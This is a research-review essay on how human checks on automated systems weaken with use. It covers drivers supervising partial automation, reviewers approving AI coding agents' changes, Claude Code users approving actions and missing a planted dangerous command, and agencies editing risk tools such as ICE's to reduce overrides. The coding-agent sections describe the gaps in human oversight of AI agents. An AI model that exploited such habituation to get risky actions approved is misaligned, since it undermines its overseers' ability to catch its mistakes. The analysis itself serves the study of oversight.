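Studies of drivers follow the same individuals over time, but only for weeks. A car with partial automation controls its own speed and steering on suitable roads, while the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. The driver's attention is the human check on the system, and a camera can record it continuously.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Volvos to three groups of drivers near Boston for four weeks each. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, measured how often drivers ate, groomed themselves, used a phone or did something similar while the car's Pilot Assist system was steering:

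| | Time distracted, weeks 1–2 | Time distracted, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it in the next two. We would expect this if they watched the new system closely, saw it steer well, and relaxed.

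The evidence for this increase is limited. Group B's figure for the second fortnight comes from a total of about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so a few long meals eaten at the wheel could have produced much of it. Group A's figure comes from one hour of driving, and its overall increase in distraction wasn't statistically significant. The first report on the trial, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, also found that drivers disengaged more with longer use, but it analysed an earlier version of group A's data, so it doesn't independently confirm the increase.

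Group C's drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, which seems to contradict the results from the other two groups. But they also used Pilot Assist far more, with about two hours per driver recorded in the first fortnight, compared with about a quarter of an hour per driver in groups A and B over the whole month. If trust depends on hours of use rather than days since delivery, group C's drivers could have gone through the cautious phase in their first few trips, and a two-week average would hide it.

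The difference may have other causes. Group C drove with later software, and its members had to report at least 100 miles of highway commuting a week. Their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Group C may therefore have started with more trust rather than gaining it quickly.

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 people who had never driven a partially automated car as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The car used small movements of the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was holding it. If it detected none, it showed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and eventually slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

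By the fourth week, the drivers were getting 26% more first reminders per mile than in the first week, but 64% fewer reminders that escalated. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts overall. In the seconds around a first reminder, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points.

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel before the car did anything unpleasant. The reminders gave them quick, consistent feedback, whereas steering mistakes by the car were presumably much rarer. The drivers may also have come to trust the steering more, but the study can't separate that from learning the reminders' limits. Anyone monitoring only escalated alerts would have concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

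### Reviewers of code written by AI

Software development now provides some of the largest records of people checking an automated system. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can run commands on a computer. When an agent proposes a change to a shared project, a human reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for corrections. Approving the change resembles following a recommendation.

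*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals during about seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the result was almost the same when every reviewer counted equally. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. Because the study compared each person's later reviews with their own earlier ones, changes in who was reviewing can't explain the rise.

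On average, reviewers made 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of habituation, because they argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. That argument is weak because a person who trusts a tool more has good reason to check it less, as the example of the two reviewers illustrates. Also, if the agents' code had improved, even a very careful reviewer would have found less to comment on.

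The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. They tried to separate the effect of each reviewer's experience from the effect of the date, and found that experience mattered more. But experience increases with time for every reviewer, and the typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. This fits growing trust in the agents, whether or not the agents deserved it.

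The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because proposals sat in a queue for longer, although nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading. A heavier workload could therefore account for some of the extra approvals and missing comments. To tell trust from fatigue, researchers would need to plant known errors in the code and see whether experienced reviewers caught fewer of them.

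### Approvals and interruptions with coding agents

A developer who works directly with an agent has to supervise its actions as well as its code. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required the user's approval by default before each action, such as running a command. Users could instead let it proceed automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, a coding agent, let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instructions.

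These figures seem to show people trusting the agent both more and less, possibly because experienced users have changed how they supervise it without supervising it less. Someone who approves each action separately can prevent a mistake by refusing permission and has little need to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run can step in only by stopping it.

To know whether total supervision fell, we would have to count refusals and interruptions together, along with the mistakes that neither prevented. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. When Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In some other cases, the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder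 tasks, which need more intervention. An interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so it can't prevent a mistake that takes effect immediately and can't be undone.

The comparison also groups sessions by how much experience the user had at the time, rather than following individuals from their first session to their 750th, so selective dropout can look like learning. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always let the agent run freely and the other 80 never do. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second are still using it after 750 sessions, the share who let it run freely has doubled from 20% to 40% (16 out of 40), although nobody has changed their behaviour.

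Some selection of this kind is likely. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, so they were unusually heavy users. Developers also differ greatly in how much freedom they give their agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that this freedom varied much more from one developer to another than from one kind of task to another. With differences that large, even moderate dropout could produce a misleading trend. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the same curve for only the people who reached 750 sessions.

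Wu and colleagues also found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The trust model predicts the opposite if hearing about a failure lowers trust the way experiencing one does. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, and a single survey can't show which came first.

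*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to perform an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they distinguish between kinds of request. The 97% approval rate means that users had few occasions to learn that reading the action requests was worthwhile. It doesn't prove that they had stopped reading them, since most of the actions were probably harmless.

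Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid participants, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests. The experiment measured missed errors directly, which the usage data and the study of code reviewers could not do. But each participant saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had answered 50 requests by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Participants also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own projects might do better.

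If the decline is real, it could have come from trust built up over a long run of harmless requests, from habituation, or from fatigue. The test can't distinguish between these causes, but each would leave people least attentive after the tool had behaved well for a long time. Anthropic, which was using these results to justify a change to its product, made automated checks the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. By default, most actions now proceed without a new user's approval, so approval habits from before and after that date aren't comparable.

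## Tools rewritten to match the people who use them

When staff reject many of a tool's recommendations, managers may decide the tool is at fault and edit it. If the new recommendations are closer to what staff were already doing, overrides fall at once. The agency's records then show rising adherence, although staff decisions are no closer to the original recommendations.

Suppose an agency handles 1,000 people, 100 at each score from 1 to 10. Its tool recommends detention at scores of 7 or more, but staff detain everyone who scores 4 or more. They override 300 recommendations to release, so adherence is 70%. Managers then lower the tool's cutoff from 7 to 5. Staff now override only the 100 recommendations for people who score 4, and adherence rises to 90%, even though all 1,000 people get the same decision as before. If the agency kept running the old version in the background, staff decisions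 would still match its recommendations 70% of the time.

Frequent overrides can be a good reason to edit a tool. If staff often release people the tool would detain, and nearly all of them return for their hearings, the tool is probably too harsh. But an override rate doesn't show whether people returned, so managers can't use it alone to tell useful corrections from mistaken ones. When staff detain people the tool would release, managers can't find out whether those people would have returned.

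US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) repeatedly edited its risk tool, at least once with the stated aim of reducing overrides. According to Frankel (2026), immigration officials have dealt with recommendations to release people both by overriding them and by altering the algorithm to recommend detention more often.

### How the immigration tool worked

ICE detains people while the government tries to deport them. In 2012 it began introducing the Risk Classification Assessment, an automated points system that recommends whether to hold or release each person. Officials in the Obama administration hoped it would make detention less common and more consistent. ICE kept the scoring rules secret until two law professors and their colleagues sued for them. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the rules.

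An officer answers up to 178 questions about the person. The tool adds up one total for danger to the public and another for the risk of flight, rates each as low, medium or high, and looks up the pair of ratings in a grid. For most people, the original grid was:

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond allowed |
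| Medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond allowed |
| High flight risk | Detain, bond allowed | Detain, bond allowed | Detain, bond allowed |

"Bond allowed" means ICE sets a sum and the person can leave after paying it. The tool recommended detention without bond only for people in special legal categories, such as those whose deportation charges make detention mandatory. Someone held without bond has to ask an immigration judge for release, if the law permits it, and often waits weeks for a hearing.

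The officer records whether they agree with the tool's recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor who departs from the recommendation must explain why in writing. But where the grid leaves the decision to the supervisor, the tool makes no recommendation, so there is nothing to override or explain.

### What supervisors rejected

ICE belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose inspector general examined the tool. DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) includes counts of 228,095 decisions from 30 July 2012 to the end of 2013. As percentages, they are:

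| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Detain, bond allowed | 64,892 | 66.2% | 27.6% | 6.2% |
| Release | 1,558 | 16.2% | 17.1% | 66.7% |
| None (supervisor decides) | 41,971 | 41.9% | 28.6% | 29.5% |

Supervisors overrode the tool in 49,861 cases, which the inspector general reported as 21.9% of all decisions. The override rate was 26.8% excluding cases in which the tool made no recommendation.

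In 86% of the overrides, the tool had recommended allowing bond and the supervisor refused it. Few overrides involved release, because the tool recommended it for fewer than 1% of people. Supervisors almost never objected when the tool recommended detention without bond.

An internal ICE review in February 2013, which Evans and Koulish obtained, identified two main reasons for the overrides. The larger was expedited removal, a procedure in which immigration officers can deport someone without a hearing. The tool recommended bond for people in this procedure, and supervisors refused it. The second was drink-driving, where supervisors refused the recommended bond in about 30% of cases involving a charge or conviction.

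Local policy explained much of the disagreement over drink-driving. Some field offices refused bond to anyone with a drink-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had told staff that the tool did not replace local guidance on bond, so a supervisor could repeatedly override the tool while following the agency's instructions. Headquarters planned to change the scoring if necessary, rather than ask these offices to change their policies.

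### The edits of 2013 and 2014

In August 2013 ICE made detention without bond the automatic result in expedited removal cases, which removed the largest source of overrides. It edited the tool more broadly in January 2014, telling field offices in a memo that the changes would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions staff were already making. ICE expected a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations".

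The edit changed the points for some offences and also the totals that counted as dangerous. A recent offence of low severity earned 2 points and one of moderate severity earned 4. Before the edit, a person with up to 4 points had a low danger rating. Afterwards, the limit was 3:

| Recent record | Before January 2014 | After January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| One charge of possessing a drug other than marijuana | 2 points, low danger | 4 points, medium danger |
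| Two minor traffic offences | 4 points, low danger | 4 points, medium danger |

Neither person had done anything new. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based these changes on supervisors' habit of detaining people with criminal records, not on evidence that people with low ratings had committed crimes after release. They add that a supervisor who detained someone in this position would often no longer have to explain the decision, because the tool had stopped recommending release.

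That change can't have reduced the override rate much, since overrides of release recommendations had made up only 1% of the total. The changes to bond mattered far more. The new grid recommended detention without bond for people with a high danger rating and a medium or high flight risk, and lower cutoffs put more people in the high danger group.

Other parts of the edit made the tool more lenient. ICE gave more weight to family and community ties, reduced the points for petty theft, and set the tool to recommend release for people with a low danger rating and a medium flight risk. These changes also fit an effort to match existing decisions, because supervisors had been releasing some people for whom the tool made no recommendation.

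ICE told the inspector general that the edits had cut the override rate from 21.9% to 7.6% in the first eight months of 2014. Counts from 2012 and 2013 show that the rate could have fallen this much without any change in supervisors' behaviour. If the tool had recommended detention without bond for all 64,892 people it recommended for bond in those years, and supervisors had made the same decisions, they would have overridden 10.9% of cases instead of 21.9%. If a rule had changed the recommendation for only the 42,957 people whom supervisors refused bond, the rate would have dropped to 3.0%. The rate ICE reported lies between these two.

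This calculation doesn't prove that supervisors stayed the same. They may have become more willing to follow the tool in 2014, or the people ICE arrested may have changed. To find out, ICE could have run the 2013 version on the 2014 cases and counted how often supervisors would have overridden it.

The fall in the override rate doesn't seem to come from leaving more decisions to supervisors, since the share of cases without a recommendation also fell slightly, from 18.4% to 15.7%. Among cases with a recommendation, the override rate fell from 26.8% to about 9%.

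The lower rate did not satisfy the inspector general. ICE had measured whether officers completed the assessment and whether its recommendations matched the decisions they would have made anyway. It had not evaluated, for example, how many of the people the tool recommended for release later absconded. The inspector general's report concluded that the tool was time-consuming and did not help officers decide whom to release.

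ICE replied that the tool's main goals were consistency, transparency and closer alignment with agency policy, and that some overrides were desirable. This defence has some merit, because a tool that predicts nothing new could still be useful if it made an office in Texas treat people the same way as an office in Maryland. But ICE should then have measured whether its offices were becoming more alike, which a national override rate can't show. By editing the tool to fit the policies of particular offices, ICE also weakened the pressure on those offices to change.

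### Comparing dissent within and between versions

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, had data on 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They mainly studied dissent, the disagreement an officer records before the supervisor decides, so dissent rates are not directly comparable with the inspector general's override rates.

As long as a version stays in use, the same facts should produce the same recommendation. A change in dissent during that time must come from the officers, the cases or the circumstances in which officers work. A change from one version to another may also come from the edit. Koulish and Calvo looked most closely at two versions, one from early in the period and one from the end:

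| Period | Officer dissent | Did ICE edit the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3, the year after the November 2012 election | 30% to just over 15% | Not according to the version number |
| From then to the low point in version 6.3 | Just over 15% to about 4% | Yes, several times |
| Version 6.3, up to October 2016 | About 4% to almost 14% | No |

Dissent fell by half between the first and last figures, but it more than tripled during the last version. That rise makes it much less likely that the overall fall came from officers slowly accepting the tool.

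Koulish and Calvo suggest that the drop within version 2.3 could reflect accommodation, meaning that officers got used to the tool and objected less. That would be a rare example of staff becoming more accepting of a tool over a year. However, ICE's change to expedited removal seems to fall within the same year. The change altered the recommendation but not the danger and flight ratings, so ICE may have made it without starting a new version in Koulish and Calvo's data. If so, some of the apparent accommodation was really the effect of ICE editing the tool. It could be a lot, because expedited removal had been the main cause of overrides.

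Between the two versions, dissent fell by a further 11 points or so. The edits can't take credit for all of this, since officers and cases could also have changed in those months. But the pattern of the remaining dissent suggests that the edits were important:

| Officer dissent when the tool rated a person as | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| High danger | 17.8% | 1.7% |

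In version 2.3, a high danger rating usually led to a recommendation that allowed bond, which many staff opposed. By version 6.3, the same rating led to a recommendation of detention without bond, and objections almost disappeared. The tool now recommended what officers wanted in these cases, but they still objected to one low rating in five. If officers had come to agree with the original tool's risk ratings, we would expect their objections to low ratings to fall at least as steeply.

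### Why dissent rose again in 2016

The rise in dissent during version 6.3 can't be due to an edit if the version really stayed the same. Dissent rose in cases with a low danger rating but barely changed in those with a high one. Koulish and Calvo attribute the rise to the approaching presidential election. Many ICE officers opposed the Obama administration's immigration policies, and some had sued over them in 2012, so recording disagreement with the administration's tool may have become a form of protest.

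Comparing dissent within a version rules out edits to the tool as the cause, but it can't show whether the officers changed or the cases did. As the election approached, the tool assessed more people with a high flight risk and a low danger rating, and officers may have had good reasons to dissent more often about them. The data also cover only one election per version. During version 6.3, the number of cases in an office closely tracked the approach of the election (a correlation of 0.85), which makes the effect of politics difficult to separate from that of a heavier workload.

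To account for changes in the cases, Koulish and Calvo used a method similar to the split between within-group change and composition. They divided the gap between dissent from low ratings and dissent from high ratings into a part that could be explained by measured features of the cases and a remainder, which they call punitive bias. The remainder was 4.7 points of a 14.9-point gap in version 2.3, and 9.9 points of an 18.6-point gap in version 6.3. Calling the whole remainder bias goes too far, because it includes anything the officers knew about a person that the data did not record. Koulish and Calvo caution that the results for the two versions aren't directly comparable.

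On Monday 26 September 2016, near the end of the campaign, the ICE officers' union announced its endorsement of Donald Trump. In the 44 days around the announcement, officers dissented from 26% of low danger ratings. They dissented from 43.5% on the Tuesday after it and 53.1% on the Wednesday. These few days give a sharper test because neither the tool nor the people arriving in ICE's offices are likely to have changed so much overnight.

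The spike was short, and the average day in this period had only about 115 low ratings, so one or two busy offices could have had a large effect on it. In a model that allowed for the trend over those weeks, the announcement widened the gap in dissent by 4.6 points, with a standard error of 2.3. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9 points. Still, the spike's timing is better evidence of a political effect than the slow rise over the year before.

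ICE's edits brought the tool much closer to officers' own preferences. If Koulish and Calvo are right about the cause, those edits produced agreement only temporarily, because politics led officers to depart from the tool within 18 months.

### Removing bond and then release

ICE made another large edit to the tool in February 2015, after the Obama administration announced new priorities for deportation. The tool stopped recommending bond for anyone. ICE also replaced most of the measures of flight risk with items that matched the new priorities. A person who had entered the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 received 14 points, and 9 were enough for a rating of high flight risk. Work authorisation and having a lawyer no longer counted in the person's favour.

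The tool typically made no recommendation for recent arrivals with no criminal record, so supervisors could detain or release them without an override appearing in the data. Center for American Progress' *ICE Officers Overwhelmingly Use Their Discretion in Favor of Detention* (2016), an advocacy group's report on LGBT immigrants, found that the tool made no recommendation in 76% of cases in fiscal year 2015. Among those eligible for release because of their vulnerability, ICE detained 88%, up from 68% the year before. Where the tool made no recommendation, this change would not appear in the override rate.

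On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. It also cut by two thirds the share of cases the tool referred to supervisors. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* points out that the 2015 and 2017 edits together left the tool with only one real recommendation, detention without bond. The tool now recommended this in more than nine cases out of ten.

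In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) measured the effect with the discontinuity method, using that date as the cutoff. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

Before the edit, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, even though the tool now recommended detaining many people it would previously have recommended for release or referred to a supervisor. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who tried to release someone against the tool's recommendation.

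Hausman could not separate the effects of the different changes made that day. The release recommendation may have had some influence on officers even though they usually rejected it, but the loss of referrals could have mattered more. In the inspector general's data from 2012 and 2013, 63% of the people ICE released on supervision had come from the group with no recommendation, and only 5% had a recommendation to release. If this was still roughly the pattern in 2017, moving most of that group to automatic detention recommendations would have prevented many releases.

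ICE had removed a recommendation that officers usually rejected and made much more use of one that they nearly always followed, so the overall adherence rate could easily have risen. Someone looking only at this rate might have concluded that officers were coming to trust the tool more, while the agency was using it to halve the number of releases.

Hausman's result suggests that the 2014 edit may have changed some supervisors' decisions as well as bringing the tool into line with what most of them already did. Under the original tool, 28% of the people recommended for bond received it. When ICE changed the recommendation for many such people to detention without bond, supervisors who had been granting bond had to override the tool and write a justification. If they responded as officers did in 2017, some of them stopped granting it. An edit based on what most supervisors do can therefore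 change what the rest do, and the next review of overrides will find even more agreement with detention.

Nobody has shown how large this effect was in 2014, but the later trend is consistent with it. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level. New enforcement policies after 2017 must also have contributed.

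The most recent figures come from a 2024 report by the same inspector general, as described in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended for detention. That is about 3.5%, compared with 1.8% in 2012 and 2013. The later version of the tool recommended detention for many people whom the first version would not have, so the rise doesn't show that staff had become twice as sceptical of it.

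The inspector general also checked 266 of these releases and found that 71% lacked sufficient justification. HSToday reports that the office in charge of the tool had been gone since January 2017 and that ICE had not given its role to another office, so it is doubtful that anyone was learning from the overrides.

### New defaults at a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool made an investigation the default for the families with the highest scores, but a supervisor could override it. Staff call this default an automatic "screen-in". From December 2016 to November 2018, the final decision was to investigate in 61% of these cases.

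An override rate of 39% is high for a default that requires a supervisor to reverse. If, for example, staff would have investigated half of these families anyway, θ, the measure of influence, is only (61 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 22%.

Some of the overrides were probably corrections. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied this hotline during a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. If the county had edited the tool to eliminate every frequent override, it might have built some of those errors into the recommendations and lost the evidence that staff were catching them.

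In late 2018 the county replaced the model and changed the defaults. The default for high-risk families was still investigation, but some low-risk families now had a default of no investigation. The county may have had good reasons for this that had nothing to do with overrides, but concurrence rates from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

One problem is that the new model ranks families differently, as Kentucky's new tool did with defendants in 2013. The families with the highest scores in 2019 might be families staff would have investigated anyway. Agreement would then rise because the model's rankings were closer to the staff's own judgement, and the tool's influence could even fall.

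The low-risk default also makes overall concurrence harder to compare over time, because it adds a new kind of agreement. Suppose staff still accept 61% of the high-risk defaults and accept 80% of the low-risk ones. If the two groups are equally large, overall concurrence is 70.5%, which is 9.5 points above the old figure even though staff treat high-risk families exactly as before. The county would have to report the two rates separately, and only the high-risk rate could be compared with an earlier figure.

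The pandemic then changed the calls. When schools closed in March 2020, teachers saw far less of their pupils and had fewer chances to report concerns. The remaining reports came from a different mix of people and probably concerned different kinds of harm. Staff were also working under unusual conditions, and home visits had become riskier. A rise or fall in concurrence after that date could come from the new model, the new defaults, the calls or the staff, and the rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

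The county could still separate some of these causes with its own records. It could run the new model on calls from 2017 and count how often staff's decisions at the time would have matched the new defaults. If they already matched 75% of the time, a concurrence rate of 75% in 2019 would not show that staff had come to rely more on the tool. The county could also run the old model on calls from 2019 to see whether staff had moved towards or away from the tool they were first given.

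## Staff turnover, training and the loss of independent skill

Even if an agency never changes its tool, staff leave, and their replacements learn the job in an office where using the tool is already routine. Turnover could raise or lower adherence, and there is little direct evidence on which happens. Staff who stay may also lose the ability to judge cases without the tool, and new staff may never develop that ability.

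### How replacing staff could change adherence

Newcomers may follow a tool more readily because they have never worked without it. A screener who took child-welfare calls for ten years before risk scores arrived has an independent sense of which families are in danger and can notice when a score seems wrong. Someone who joins in the tool's fifth year learns what a dangerous case looks like partly from the scores.

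This would also make the tool's influence harder to measure, because newcomers' unaided judgement may already reflect the tool. If researchers hid the recommendation in half of the newcomers' cases, as in the Dane County trial, the newcomers might decide both halves in much the same way. The measured influence would then be small even if the tool had shaped their whole approach.

Departing staff also take their knowledge of when the tool fails. Experienced screeners may have learned, for example, that scores are too low for families who have just moved from another state and have few local records. Unless somebody writes this down, their successors have to learn it themselves. Adherence would then rise in the cases where it should be low, though these may be too few to change the overall rate much.

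An agency may train everyone at launch and then leave later recruits to learn from colleagues. How this affects recruits' use of the tool depends on what the training taught. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training sessions in Virginia encouraged judges to use the score, so judges appointed after the sessions ended might use it less. If the training had concentrated on the tool's blind spots, judges who missed it might trust the tool too much.

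Turnover can also lower adherence when a tool's champions leave. Colleagues may follow the tool mainly because a chief judge campaigned for it or a supervisor asks about every override. A successor with no stake in the project may stop asking about overrides.

All of this takes time, especially in courts. Virginia's circuit judges serve eight-year terms, according to Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief, so only about a quarter would finish a term in any two years, and many of those would stay on. Turnover is therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop in the score's influence there, which seems to have happened within about three years of the launch. Turnover could have mattered more over the following decade.

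### How much judges differ from one another

Replacing staff changes adherence only if individuals differ in how often they follow the tool. In RAND's 2024 study of bail decisions, Shamena Anwar and colleagues calculated how often each judge followed recommendations to release. They then looked for judges' characteristics that predicted this rate, and compared outcomes for defendants assigned to judges with high and low rates.

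As noted earlier, 15% of the judges followed fewer than 40% of these recommendations and 22% followed more than 70%. If the rates form a bell curve, the average judge followed about 57%, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. We can use this to estimate what turnover would do if newcomers were no different on average from the judges they replaced:

| | Judges replaced | Typical change in overall adherence |
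|---|---|---|
| Court with 10 judges | 3 | 4 points, up or down |
| State with 200 judges | 60 | 1 point, up or down |

A few retirements can noticeably change a small court's adherence rate by chance, but in a large state the differences between departing and new judges mostly cancel out. If a large state replaced 30% of its judges, turnover alone would raise its rate by eight percentage points only if the new judges followed the tool about 27 points more often than the judges they replaced.

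Anwar and colleagues found that judges' age, previous occupation and the area they represented predicted how often they followed the tool. If a state began to appoint more former prosecutors, for instance, the new judges could follow the tool more or less often than their predecessors did. Area probably makes new judges more like their predecessors. If its effect reflects local custom, newcomers may adopt the habits of the courthouse, and replacing judges would change adherence little.

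Half of the variation in how often judges followed the tool was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers observed. If that means half of the variance, two judges who matched on every observed characteristic would still differ by about 13 points on average. Some of this difference may be chance, since a judge with few cases can have an unusual rate without having unusual views. Still, the unexplained variation means an agency can't reliably predict from a new judge's background how often that judge will follow the tool.

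The judges who overrode the tool often did so because they gave more weight than it did to factors such as criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Judges with high adherence released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low adherence, yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. One judge's retirement can therefore greatly affect defendants in that courtroom, even when it doesn't visibly change the state's adherence rate.

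### Comparing newcomers with veterans

A direct test of the turnover theory would compare judges appointed before a tool arrived with judges appointed afterwards. The main Kentucky and Virginia studies don't report this comparison. Stevenson and Doleac come closest, saying in a footnote that they checked whether judges' responses to Virginia's score varied with experience. They measured each judge's response by the jump in sentences at the cutoff, but left out the results because they were not robust enough. They describe this measure as noisy, so experience could still matter.

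Even a clear correlation between experience and adherence would be hard to interpret, because in any given year the judges with under five years' experience are also those appointed in the last five years. If they followed the tool more, they might do so because they had never worked without it, or because new judges in any period are cautious and grateful for guidance. The age difference in the RAND study is hard to interpret for the same reason.

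Researchers could separate these explanations if counties had adopted the same tool in different years. For example, two judges might both have joined the bench in 2015, one in a county that had used the tool since 2013 and the other in a county that adopted it in 2017. By 2020 they would have equal experience, but only the second would have decided cases without the tool. The study would need records that link each recommendation and decision to a judge, along with the judge's start date and training. To test retraining, a probation department could retrain its offices in random order and compare officers who had just taken the course with those still waiting for it.

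Evidence from hospitals, where newcomers and veterans work side by side, doesn't suggest that newcomers defer more. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers an emergency department where doctors overrode about two thirds of drug alerts. Residents, who are still in specialist training, overrode the largest share, followed by fellows and then senior faculty. This may partly reflect the cases they handled, because doctors overrode 63.5% of alerts for the least severely ill patients and 57.1% for the most severely ill. Residents may also enter orders that a senior doctor has already decided on.

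Experienced clinicians don't necessarily make better use of overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by 62 primary care clinicians. Reviewers considered 58% of the staff physicians' overrides appropriate, compared with 78% of those by doctors in training, but there were only four trainees and the difference could easily be chance. Staff physicians differed more clearly in how often they followed through. When an override was appropriate, they carried out the action they had intended 47% of the time, compared with 75% for all the other clinicians combined.

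Adherence can also fall without turnover. Cha and colleagues saw the override rate rise among a fixed group of doctors in Seoul.

### Keeping the power to override without the skill

An override is useful only if the person can tell which recommendations are wrong. Suppose a tool makes 10 mistakes in every 100 yes-or-no decisions, and two reviewers each override 10 of its recommendations:

| | Skilled reviewer | Reviewer who can't tell |
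|---|---|---|
| Overrides that correct a mistake | 6 | 1 |
| Overrides that create a mistake | 4 | 9 |
| Mistakes left after review | 8 | 18 |
| Adherence rate | 90% | 90% |

The second reviewer does worse than the tool would alone. If the first reviewer gradually became like the second, the agency's adherence rate would stay at 90%. To detect the change, the agency would have to measure how well staff judge cases without the tool.

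Researchers have compared the same doctors with and without AI help in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. They are only a rough analogue of a risk tool because they direct the doctor's attention instead of scoring a case.

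### Unaided detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system was then active only on some days, under the rules of a separate trial. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

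| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60.

After the AI was introduced, detection was about three points higher with it than without it. But detection with AI was about three points lower than it had been before anyone had the system, though this second difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because their control groups consisted of doctors who had already come to rely on it. Trials of risk tools could have the same problem if they begin long after adoption.

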